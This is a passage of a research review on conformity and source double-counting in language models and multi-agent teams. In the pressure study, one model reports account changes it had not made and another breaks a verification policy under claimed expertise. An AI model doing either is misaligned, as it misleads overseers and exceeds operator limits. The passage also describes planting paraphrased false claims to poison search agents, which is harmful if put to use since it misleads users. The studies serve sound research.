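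Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the failures to three pathways, only one of which is sycophancy. In sycophantic conformity, agents adopt the most common answer from the previous round, which they did up to 85.5% of the time. In contextual fragility, peers' reasoning leads an agent to abandon a right answer, which happened to up to 70.0% of right answers. In consensus collapse, the final vote discards a right answer that at least one agent gave. In the largest such gap, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer for 53.0% of the maths problems, but the team answered only 20.7% correctly, a difference of 32.3 points.

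The highest figures for contextual fragility and consensus collapse both come from Ministral on maths, and they may be weak evidence of peer influence. Agents were limited to 350 tokens per reply on these problems. In a test of the same limit on the exam questions, 82.2% of Ministral's replies were invalid, mostly because they reached the limit before giving an answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that the limit caused much of the model's apparent decline. A gap between the best agent and the team vote can also arise without peer influence. On maths, the gap was larger under self-correction than in debate for both Qwen (9.3 points against 5.7) and Llama (13.7 against 9.3).

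The 85.5% for sycophantic conformity comes from Qwen on the exam questions. The definition of this rate does not clearly exclude agents that already held the most common answer, and Qwen's agents agreed 81.7% of the time even when none saw a peer's answer. The effect of debate is clearer in the level of agreement, which rose to 90.1%. For Llama on maths, agreement was 67.6% in debate, 46.5% under self-correction and 40.1% with unrelated reasoning.

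Relevant answers from peers therefore increase agreement among agents, while extra text alone does not. But the noise control removed both the peers' views on the question and the answer itself. Under all three explanations, agreement should fall when both are missing.

### Removing the speaker

To separate the effect of the peers from the effect of their answer, an experimenter has to remove the peers and keep the answer. Hu and Qu (2026) did this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, testing six open-weight models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families) on seven sets of questions.

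1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the experimenters record the probability it gives each option.
2. They add six lines to the prompt, all asserting the wrong option that the model found most plausible.
3. They ask the question again and record the new probabilities. The model always gives its most probable option, so any change comes from the added text and not from random sampling.

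In the speaker-free version, each line reads "The answer is X", under a heading that says only that the text appeared before the final answer. Other versions attribute the same answer to numbered people ("Person 1"), to named peers speaking conversationally ("Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is X"), or to a panel of expert professors.

With no speaker, models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when the experimenters only asked them to double-check. The rate was 57.4% with numbered people, 66.8% with named peers and 79.4% with the expert panel. Compared with no speaker, only the expert panel clearly raised the rate, and numbered people lowered it.

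How much of the conformity is due to the speaker depends on the baseline. If we subtract the 10.3%, the speaker-free effect is 81% as large as the effect of the expert panel. But models also gave up right answers when all six lines supported those answers, 25.7% of the time with no speaker and 15.7% with experts. Nothing was pushing them toward a wrong answer in those cases, so some of the 66.5% must be instability. Two fairer measures are how much the rate changes when only the asserted answer changes from right to wrong, and how much probability moves to the wrong answer. The table gives the speaker-free effect as a percentage of the effect with each kind of speaker, calculated from the averages that Hu and Qu report.

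| Speaker | Net of double-checking | Wrong lines minus right lines | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered people | 119% | 125% | 107% |
| Named peers | 99% | 81% | 74% |
| Panel of experts | 81% | 64% | 57% |

On every measure, more than half of the average effect occurs without a speaker, but models differ widely. Removing the numbered people raised the rate from 60.9% to 91.8% for Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 77.8% to 68.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

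These percentages are shares of the effect only if the effects of speaker and text are additive. The experiment shows that most of the effect can occur without a speaker, but a model could in principle respond to the text when it stands alone and to the speakers when there are some. The model may also treat the user as the speaker of the unattributed text, because the user's message contains it. However, a user who pastes in a corrupted log isn't obviously endorsing it, and the rate stayed at 67.7% when the prompt presented the same answer as part of such a log. The rate reached 80.4% when the prompt presented the answer as a retrieved reference.

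Hu and Qu also ran tests that help show whether models treat the six lines as evidence or merely react to their presence. When the lines asserted an option that did not exist, models abandoned only 15.2% of their right answers, so they weren't just copying any letter in the prompt. Rewording the lines made almost no difference, with models abandoning 65.9% of their right answers.

The most informative test, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two of the question sets, changed only a short clause introducing the lines. The models gave up 97.0% of their right answers when the lines had no introduction, 98.9% when they were labeled as a retrieved reference, and 52.0% when they were labeled as an unrelated random string. Double-checking alone led the same models to give up 7.5% on the same question sets, so labeling the text as random removed about half of its effect. That reduction fits the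 evidence explanation, while the remaining effect looks like presence. However, six identical English sentences don't look much like a random string. If the models didn't treat the lines as random despite the label, evidence also explains part of the remaining effect.

A single unattributed line produced a rate of 91.6% in these two models, compared with 51.3% for a single named speaker. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models conform to fit in with a group.

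The result may not carry over to free-form answers. With the options hidden, models abandoned 75.4% of their right answers after reading the lines with no speaker. They abandoned about 49% when asked to double-check, so the lines added only 26.5 points.

### Telling agents that only correct answers count

Paying people for correct answers reduced conformity in Franzen and Mader's replication of Asch's experiment. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tried a similar intervention on debating agents. Groups of three agents, using various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, debated for two rounds. Debate often lowered their accuracy. One Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, although a group with one agent of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared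 it, which all three explanations predict.

The intervention was a system prompt that set the agent's goal as maximising its total payoff, with a payoff of 1 if its answer matched the truth and 0 otherwise. Changes from right to wrong answers did not fall significantly, and in many cases they became more common.

This prompt should have helped if the agents were giving answers they believed were wrong in order to keep harmony, but its failure doesn't refute sycophancy. No agent actually received a payoff, and the experiment didn't check whether the prompt changed what the agents were trying to do. If training made agreement a habit, a sentence about payoffs may be too weak to break it. A more convincing test would first show that the prompt reduces sycophancy toward users, for which there is good evidence, and then test whether it reduces conformity to peers.

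The result is consistent with the evidence explanation, because an agent that already uses its peers' answers to help it answer correctly has no reason to stop when told to be correct. It might rely on them more, as people did when Baron and colleagues paid them for correct answers on a hard task. The ordinary debate prompt also tells agents to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", and Yao and colleagues used nearly the same wording in their debates. Some of the behavior both studies measured may therefore come from agents following this instruction.

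Wynn and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism, sycophancy included, explains why debates fail, because the patterns vary too much between models and tasks.

### Votes with no right answer

On a factual question, it is hard to rule out that a model follows its peers because they may be right. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) therefore used a question with no right answer. They told the model that it was one of 20 people at a meeting who would vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. They assigned it a private preference for one fruit and told it that everyone it had asked preferred the other. The conformity rate is the share of votes for the peers' fruit. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, changing one detail of the social setting at a time.

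| Change to the prompt | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The ballot is named instead of secret | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The peers are regular colleagues, not one-time collaborators | 4 of 6 |
| The peers have seen the room's wall colour and lighting | 5 of 6 |
| The speaker's earlier proposals won support from the group | 4 of 6 |
| The speaker wears the same colour of shirt as an influential speaker | 3 of 6 |

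The comparison between named and secret ballots is the best evidence for the agreement explanation. The two versions are otherwise identical, including the peers' opinions, so the evidence and presence explanations both predict no difference. GPT-5.1 did not respond to the named ballot alone but conformed much more when the vote affected its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of the first four changes.

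The result about better-informed peers shows that the evidence explanation also applies, often to the same models. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Someone whose proposals keep winning support may have good judgement, so a model that follows them could be responding to evidence. Shirt colour is not evidence about fruit, but its effect was also the least consistent. Of the other three models, two never conformed in either version and one conformed less.

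These results may not carry over to factual questions, for several reasons. Following the group didn't make the models less accurate, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of sycophancy. The prompt had just assigned the models the preference they gave up, and an employee who doesn't much care about fruit might sensibly go along with colleagues. The models may simply have played that part well. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but at a temperature of zero or close to it for every model except GPT-5.1. At that setting a model gives nearly the same reply each time, so the repetitions add little information.

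They also compared how the named ballot and the better-informed peers changed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. The changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers, which they take as a sign of two different mechanisms. However, the two prompts also contain different words, which alone could produce the difference.

### Pressure from a user

In October 2026, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues tested how seven models respond to different kinds of pressure (*Correction or Manipulation?*, 2026). The pressure came from a simulated user, not from peers, but the study separates several cues that conformity experiments usually combine. In the first part, the user disputed answers that the model had given consistently, some right and some wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook.

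The study measures discrimination with d′, which equals z(H) − z(F). H is the share of conversations in which the model gives way to a user who is right, F is the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that gives way equally often in both cases has a d′ of zero. A model with an H of 80% and an F of 20% has a d′ of 1.68.

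GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave way to a wrong user at most 25% of the time and had a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave way 55 to 97% of the time, depending on the kind of pressure, and three Ministral 3 models did so 53 to 81% of the time. Their d′ was always below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way 96 to 100% of the time, but changed only 4% of its right answers when asked to double-check. Most of the user's messages ended by asking the model to change its answer to a specific option, so some of the models' changes could be obedience to that request.

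If conformity comes from a tendency to please the user, stronger pressure should make a model give way more often. This happened only with Ministral 14B. The GPT-6 models gave way less often when the wording was stronger, and when pressure rose over several turns, models were almost always most likely to give way on the first turn.

Citations had a larger effect, making five of the seven models more willing to give way to the user than plain disagreement did, as one would expect if models treat a reference as evidence. But no model could look the reference up, and four models also became worse at telling when the user was right. The cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so recognising the real ones should have made a model better at this.

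Basta and colleagues tested claimed consensus only in the second part of the study, where the model acted as a customer-support agent. Its policy allowed it to change an account's email address only if a system message said the user had passed verification. Users pressed for the change by claiming expertise, saying that others agreed, repeating the demand or citing a source. Five of the models, including both GPT-6 models, never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Ministral 3B broke the policy in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the user had claimed expertise. Claiming expertise worked 36% of the time, while claimed consensus and every other kind of pressure worked at most 5% of the time. Ministral 8B rarely broke the policy, but it refused half of the verified requests and sometimes reported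 changes it had not made.

Llama 3.3 70B was among the five, although it had given up nearly every right answer under pressure, so giving up an answer need not reflect a general drive to please. As a support agent, the model had a rule about what counted as proof and a reliable message showing whether the user had met it, but it had neither when a user disputed its answer to an exam question. The study does not show how claimed consensus affects factual answers.

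### How much each explanation accounts for

Sycophancy toward the group seems to be a real but minor cause of conformity on factual questions, at least in small models. In the six models that Hu and Qu tested, attributing the text to an expert panel instead of leaving it anonymous accounts for 19% to 43% of the panel's total effect, depending on the measure. If the effects of speaker and text are additive, this is roughly the most that sycophancy toward the experts could explain. Its true share is probably lower, because experts are also better evidence than an anonymous line of text. The upper limit is 1% to 26% for named peers, and for numbered people there is on average no effect left for sycophancy to explain.

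The rest of the conformity is divided between evidence and presence, in proportions that are much less certain. The random-string test suggests about half each, but it covers two models, and its result depends on whether they believed the description.

Frontier models probably differ. The six that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested barely moved toward words that clearly changed a sentence's meaning, so presence alone cannot explain why they followed the group elsewhere. The GPT-6 models can also tell right users from wrong ones, which fits the evidence explanation better than the other two. But Hu and Qu leave the speaker-free test of frontier models to future work, and without it nobody can measure how much any of the three explanations contributes to these models' conformity.

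The ballot experiment shows that some models respond to who will see their answer. To measure how much this affects accuracy, researchers could repeat the comparison between named and secret ballots on factual questions, once with answers attributed to speakers and once with the same answers unattributed.

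## Counting repeated reports as separate evidence

Agreement among sources is good evidence only if the sources could have disagreed. When ten newspapers print the same agency story, only one reporter has looked into the matter, so treating the articles as ten confirmations counts the same evidence ten times.

A newspaper that reprints whatever its news agency sends will reprint a story whether it is true or false. Under the Bayesian benchmark, such reprints therefore add nothing to the log-odds, no matter how many there are. If the newspaper checks stories first, it will reprint false ones less often than true ones. Its article is then partly independent of the original and should add something to the log-odds.

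Reports can also be partly independent because they share only some of their errors. If three people read the same thermometer, comparing their readings corrects for one person's misreading but not for a fault in the thermometer.

The double-counting study by Shao and colleagues uses reports of this kind. A hidden state is either 0 or 1. Each of two sources has its own reading of the state and sends three reports, any of which may misstate that reading. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the errors in reports from the same source have a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.

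At a correlation of 0.3, a source's reading is right 74.9% of the time, and each report misstates that reading 19.9% of the time. A second agreeing report from the same source adds 53% as much evidence as the first, and a third adds 18%. Even a thousand agreeing reports would provide less evidence than 1.8 independent ones, because they can only show what the source's reading was, and that reading is wrong a quarter of the time.

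### A worked case

In one of the study's prompts, the two states are equally likely at the start and the correlation is 0.3. The first source reports 1 all three times. The second source reports 1, then 0, then 1.

A single independent report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The first source's three reports count as 1.70 independent ones, so they multiply the odds by 2.87. The second source's 0 cancels one of its 1s, leaving the equivalent of a single report, which multiplies the odds by 1.86. The exact odds that the state is 1 are therefore 2.87 × 1.86 = 5.33.

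| Way of counting | Odds | Probability that the state is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5.33 | 84% |
| All six reports as independent | 11.9 | 92% |
| Only the earliest report from each source | 3.45 | 78% |
| Only the earliest report, if the second source's 0 had arrived first | 1 | 50% |

Treating the reports as independent overstates the evidence, while counting each source once understates it. Counting each source once also makes the answer in the last row depend on the order in which the reports arrive, even though that order carries no information. If the second source's 0 had arrived first, the rule would have weighed one report against another and returned 50%, but the exact answer would still be 84%.

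Partly for this reason, when the correlation is 0.3, counting only the earliest report from each source is less accurate on average than treating all the reports as independent. The mean squared distance from the exact probability is 0.0235 for the first method and 0.0092 for the second. At a correlation of 0.6, treating the reports as independent is less accurate (0.0209 against 0.0117). Giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its three reports, removes the dependence on order and is more accurate than either method, with an error of 0.0052 at 0.3 and 0.0012 at 0.6.

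### Which models discount dependent reports

Shao and colleagues gave such prompts to four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. The prompts stated all the values needed, so the models only had to calculate the probability. The table shows the weight that three of the models gave to three agreeing reports from one source, expressed as an equivalent number of independent reports. The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave almost the same weights as Claude Opus 5.5.

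| Correlation | Exact weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.12 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not double count repeated reports. Without advice on counting, they came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. When the prompt labelled both a word-for-word copy and a rewording of a report with the original's ID, they treated the two almost identically. They gave a new report from the same source exactly the correct extra weight.

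Haiku 5.5 did double count. At a correlation of 1, the second and third reports add nothing, but the model gave the three together a weight of 2.91. Part of the excess is general overconfidence, since it also gave too much weight to independent reports. Two open-weight models also double counted at full dependence, with weights of 3.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.5 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-6 Luna instead repeated the stated prior in more than half of its answers, so it hardly used the reports.

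These starting points explain why following the instruction to count each source once could make a model less accurate. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already had the exact probability. When the reports were independent and the models followed the instruction, they replaced it with the rule's cruder estimate, and their typical error (root mean square) rose from almost zero to 21 percentage points. Haiku 5.5 followed the instruction nearly every time. Its typical error rose from 12 to 21 points when the reports were independent and fell from 18 to 3 when they were fully dependent.

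Luna matched the rule's output in 165 cases with independent reports, but in 164 of them that output was the same as the prior, so Luna may again have only been repeating the prior. The instruction still helped on average, apparently because it led Luna to use the reports a little more.

The comparison between models is confounded because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol ran with reasoning on at a low setting, while Haiku 5.5 and Luna ran without it. Haiku might well discount dependent reports if it could work through the calculation first.

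The prompts also made the task much easier by stating the correlation. In an exploratory run, Shao and colleagues replaced the correlation with a verbal description of how dependent the reports were. Opus 5.5 then matched the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. A verbal description is too imprecise to expect exact matches, and both models still adjusted their weights to the level of dependence. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus made only a small error, giving three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70.

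### Copies of a news story

News articles don't come with information about how their errors are correlated. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so lacked the counterparts of many copies. Of 150 matches they examined, most were agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The researchers labelled these matches with the help of an AI assistant and checked only some of the labels.

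They then tested whether language models treat such copies as confirmation. Each model acted as a judge that read short reports and answered whether a claim was true or false. The claims concerned invented people ("Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima"), so the judges had no prior knowledge of them. Each report consisted of the claim and the name of an invented outlet. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each judge accepted. All four models were at least a generation old when the experiment ran in late October and early November 2026.

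| False claims accepted (%) | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten identical reports | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Ten identical reports, with the same note | 51 | 57 | 20 | 0 |

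The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, and almost never accepted a claim without a report. Accepting a false claim was therefore not in itself a mistake, since the judge had no way to tell from the prompt that it was false. The relevant result is whether copies of a report changed the judge's answer.

Repeating a report clearly increased acceptance in the two small models. With three identical reports instead of one, acceptance rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any single report, so repetition could add little. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64% to 76%, was not statistically significant.

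A True-or-False question can exaggerate such effects, because a judge whose confidence moves only from 45% to 55% will switch its answer. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "Unsure", phi4 answered True to 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three identical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of True answers rose from 11% to 59%, and nearly all its other answers were Unsure. Repeating a report therefore led both models to accept many claims they had doubted, including the model whose True-or-False answers had hardly changed.

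Without the note, though, these may not have been errors. Three reporters who separately learned where someone was born could easily write the same short sentence, so identical wording is weak evidence of copying here. Identical wording across whole articles would be much stronger evidence.

This excuse does not apply when the note is included, because the note told the judge that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. By the benchmark, acceptance should then have returned to its level for a single report. For Llama 3.2 and phi4, it stayed close to its level for three reports, which is double counting.

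Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have overcorrected. It accepted 64% of claims after one ordinary report, but rejected every claim, including the true ones, after three reports with a note labelling them as one source. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources. But some of this difference may come from forcing the judge to choose. When it could answer Unsure, it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims after a single report without one, so its responses in the two conditions were much closer than 64% and zero suggest.

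Stating the origin in a table, without an instruction, worked about as well on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 1% of the claims. The table also lowered acceptance to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2, but it had no effect on phi4.

### Different wording and different outlets

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when three outlets reported it in different words, but 76% when the words were identical. Metales and colleagues caution that different wording does not establish separate reporting, and their experiment shows only that the judging model reacts to variety in wording. That reaction would be sensible if different wording were good evidence of separate reporting. When a note described the differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell to 36%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed at 97% and phi4's at 99%.

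Wording is also easy to change. The researchers had three language models each rewrite 200 news articles while keeping every fact, and a standard text-similarity detector linked none of the rewrites to their originals. A judge that treats new wording as a sign of a new source is therefore easy to fool.

The two small models also responded to the number of outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted no claims when all three identical reports came from the same outlet, and phi4 accepted 62%. Counting outlets is better than counting articles, but it doesn't help with agency stories, which are meant to appear at many outlets.

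For both small models, ten copies were less persuasive than three. Some of phi4's decline came from answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but acceptance was still only 61% when the researchers left those out. Three copies placed among seven unrelated reports still persuaded phi4 93% of the time, so prompt length doesn't explain the rest. GPT-6 Sol showed a similar drop between two and ten participants on one of the sentence-completion questions described earlier. Models may treat so much repetition as a sign that something is wrong. Identical text under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News also persuaded phi4 less often than the same text from three invented outlets (55% against 90%), which fits that explanation.

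### Repetition among retrieved documents

A web search returns texts that are longer than these and contain arguments, often with some texts on each side. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected such texts into GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 paragraphs from web pages. The average question has 4.5 paragraphs arguing for yes and 4.7 for no. Naphade tested four models from 2024 and 2025.

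In the repetition test, every document contradicted the answer the model had given on its own. The model saw a growing number of documents, up to ten, that were either all distinct or all paraphrases of one document.

| Model | Changed its answer: distinct documents | Changed its answer: paraphrases | Documents needed: distinct | Documents needed: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
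| Gemini 2.5 Flash model | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Every model changed its answer more often after reading paraphrases of one document than after reading distinct documents. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it several times, and concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus.

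The last two columns complicate that conclusion. They cover only the questions on which the model changed its answer, and it needed fewer distinct documents than paraphrases to do so. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents were more persuasive than paraphrases in sets of one or two, and paraphrases became more persuasive only in larger sets.

The later advantage may come partly from how many documents were available. Each side had fewer than five paragraphs on average, so the distinct set would often have run out well before ten, while a language model can write any number of paraphrases. Naphade does not report whether the two conditions had equal numbers of documents. If they did not, some of the extra changes come from having more text, but that would still be a fault because the extra paraphrases carried no new evidence.

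Repetition mattered less when the model began with one document on each side, and it took more documents to change any model's answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, additional distinct documents had more effect than paraphrases, as they should, but in the smaller models paraphrases still sometimes had more effect. This is encouraging for agents that search for both sides of a question, at least if they use larger models.

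When given one document supporting their original answer and one opposing it, models also kept that answer more often if the supporting document came first. The effect was small (3.5% for Llama 3.1 70B), but order should have had no effect. The result also counts against the idea that models generally favour the most recent evidence, which was raised earlier to explain the conflicting results on conformity and cascades.

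When the models saw all the documents for a question, their answers agreed with the majority of documents 68% to 73% of the time. Much of this agreement existed before they read the documents, so these rates alone don't show that the models were counting them. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the majority 69% of the time and changed only 12.1% of its answers after reading the documents, so it must have already agreed with the majority on at least about 57% of the questions.

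The majority in GroupQA is also not a good guide to the truth. The documents came from searching for each claim and for its opposite, so the number on each side partly reflects the search terms. The dataset has no answer key, so it can show that models respond to repetition, but not how often repetition led them to a wrong answer.

### Search agents and the removal of copies

Copies pose another risk to an agent that runs its own searches because they take up space in the results. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning follow paraphrased "echoes" of a false claim planted among 21 million Wikipedia passages. The agents could search up to four times and saw only the top three passages each time, so three echoes that match a query closely enough can fill the results and crowd out the passage with the true answer. An agent that never sees the minority evidence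 will get the question wrong even if it correctly weighs everything it does see.

Removing the copies first would address both problems. Metales and colleagues tried this on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. A detector grouped articles that seemed to copy each other, and the judge received only one report from each group. Phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from 57% to 9% when the claims were copied word for word, and from 67% to 14% when they were reworded. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount but accepted 10 percentage points fewer true claims, because repetition had also increased its acceptance of those. The result for word-for-word copies is partly circular, since the researchers had used the same detector to find those articles.

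A second test was needed to catch the rewrites. It checks how many of an article's names, dates and figures are missing from an earlier article on the same subject. The test works on rewrites by language models, which tend to keep these details, but it detected only 11 of 63 agency stories reworked by journalists, who usually add details of their own.

Counting apparent sources can fail even with a good copy detector. A detector that catches 92% of copies will miss at least one of ten copies 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and the missed copy will be counted as a second source. In a simulation where each false claim had ten copies, a rule that accepted any claim with at least two apparent sources accepted 57% of the false claims and only half of the true ones, because the other half had a single source.

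Removing copies also doesn't help when outlets agree on a false claim and then each write their own story. In the test on real articles, phi4 accepted 62% of such claims when it saw every report and 61% when it saw one report per group.

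## What happens to evidence that only one agent holds

Removing copies protects a lone report only if that report reaches whoever makes the decision. In a team of agents, an important fact may appear in one agent's instructions and nowhere else. The team can fail to use it in three ways:

- The agent that holds the fact never reports it.
- The agent reports it, but the others ignore it.
- The discussion brings out the fact, but the final decision goes by the number of votes.

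A group of agents can reach the same wrong answer because the agent holding a fact never reports it, because the other agents ignore it after it is reported, or because a vote count overrides it. Only the second case shows that agents give minority evidence too little weight. In the first, the other agents never saw the fact, and in the third, the error comes from the vote count, which a developer can replace without changing the model.

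### The hidden-profile task

Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, which date from a 1985 study by Stasser and Titus. In these tasks, everyone in a group knows facts that favour a wrong option, and each member also has private information. The right option becomes clear only when they combine what they know.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the task for language models in a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one example, four agents lead a village that must evacuate. They can cross a bridge to West City, drive through a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school with little privacy,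 and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent has one further fact:

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel. |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck. |

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by the driveway. But none of these facts means much alone. An agent that doesn't know about the dam may even find it reassuring that the river is below the level of the bridge. If it reports only what seems important, it could easily leave out the river level.

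Li and colleagues first gave three such tasks to groups of GPT-4.1 agents and to 96 people in groups of four. The people chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned money for a right answer. The table shows how often individual members chose the right option.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
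| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed 31% of the gap between the first and last columns for GPT-4.1 and 54% for people. Human groups also lose much of what their members know.

The full benchmark has 65 tasks, 57 of them written by GPT-4.1. Across 15 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Guessing among three options would do about as well as discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts, while discussion didn't help GPT-5-Nano. Models that did well alone didn't always do well in groups. The GPT-5 models, for example, did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

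These scores don't show how often teams fail in ordinary work. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided among them. The benchmark therefore consists of cases in which the shared facts mislead.

### Why the right answer does not emerge

Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round to find out whether agents fail to report facts or fail to use them. In a separate condition, they added an agent that summarised the disclosed facts after each round. They tested both changes on 18 of the tasks.

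| Accuracy after discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a summary each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| With full disclosure at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The table's scores for ordinary discussion are lower than those elsewhere in the study, where GPT-4.1 reached 32.1% on four-agent tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0% on the whole benchmark. The table therefore probably overstates the gain from disclosure, but the gain is large even compared with those higher scores. Once every agent could see the decisive facts, both models almost always used them, including facts that only one agent had supplied.

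Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail at bringing out information rather than at reasoning over it. That seems right for GPT-4.1. The summary result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is harder to explain this way, because a summary adds no new facts. Either the agents had already mentioned many of the facts without using them, or seeing a summary led them to disclose more.

Agents stay silent partly because they don't know what the others lack. When the experimenters told GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ, accuracy on the three original tasks rose from 23.3% to 36.7%. Telling them to share all their information raised accuracy to 46.7%.

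The prompt may also have contributed, since it told agents to keep each reply to one or two sentences. In the evacuation example, each of the four agents knows seven common facts and one private one. If each agent mentions one fact at random, each private fact has a 12.5% chance of being mentioned, while each common fact has a 41% chance because any of the four agents could mention it. Common facts therefore dominate a short discussion even if no agent prefers them. Agents in the weaker groups also agreed on an option before anyone had mentioned the private facts.

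GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed low even when the agents talked for longer. It was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the drop between 15 and 20 rounds may be due to chance.

Accuracy fell from 51.4% for groups of three agents to 2.3% for groups of seven. Some of this decline is expected because the tasks usually require every private fact. If each agent had an 80% chance of reporting its fact, three agents would report all the facts 51% of the time, and seven agents would do so only 21% of the time. The observed decline was steeper, but the result for seven agents comes from only five tasks.

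### Disagreement that agents keep to themselves

An agent can also reach the right answer and still support the majority in public. Its private evidence then has no effect on the group, much like the private signals of people who join an information cascade. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model when this stops a group from correcting itself. Their model uses three quantities:

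- The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority publicly gives the majority's answer.
- The internalisation rate, a, is how often such an agent then adopts that answer privately too.
- The net correction rate, γ, measures how much more often agents that see disagreement move to the right answer than away from it.

Suppose nearly everyone in a large group is wrong. In each round, withholding shrinks the correct minority by a proportion ca, because those agents stay silent and then change their minds. Open disagreement increases it by (1 − c)γ. The minority therefore grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which is the same as saying that c must be below a critical rate:

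c* = γ/(γ + a)

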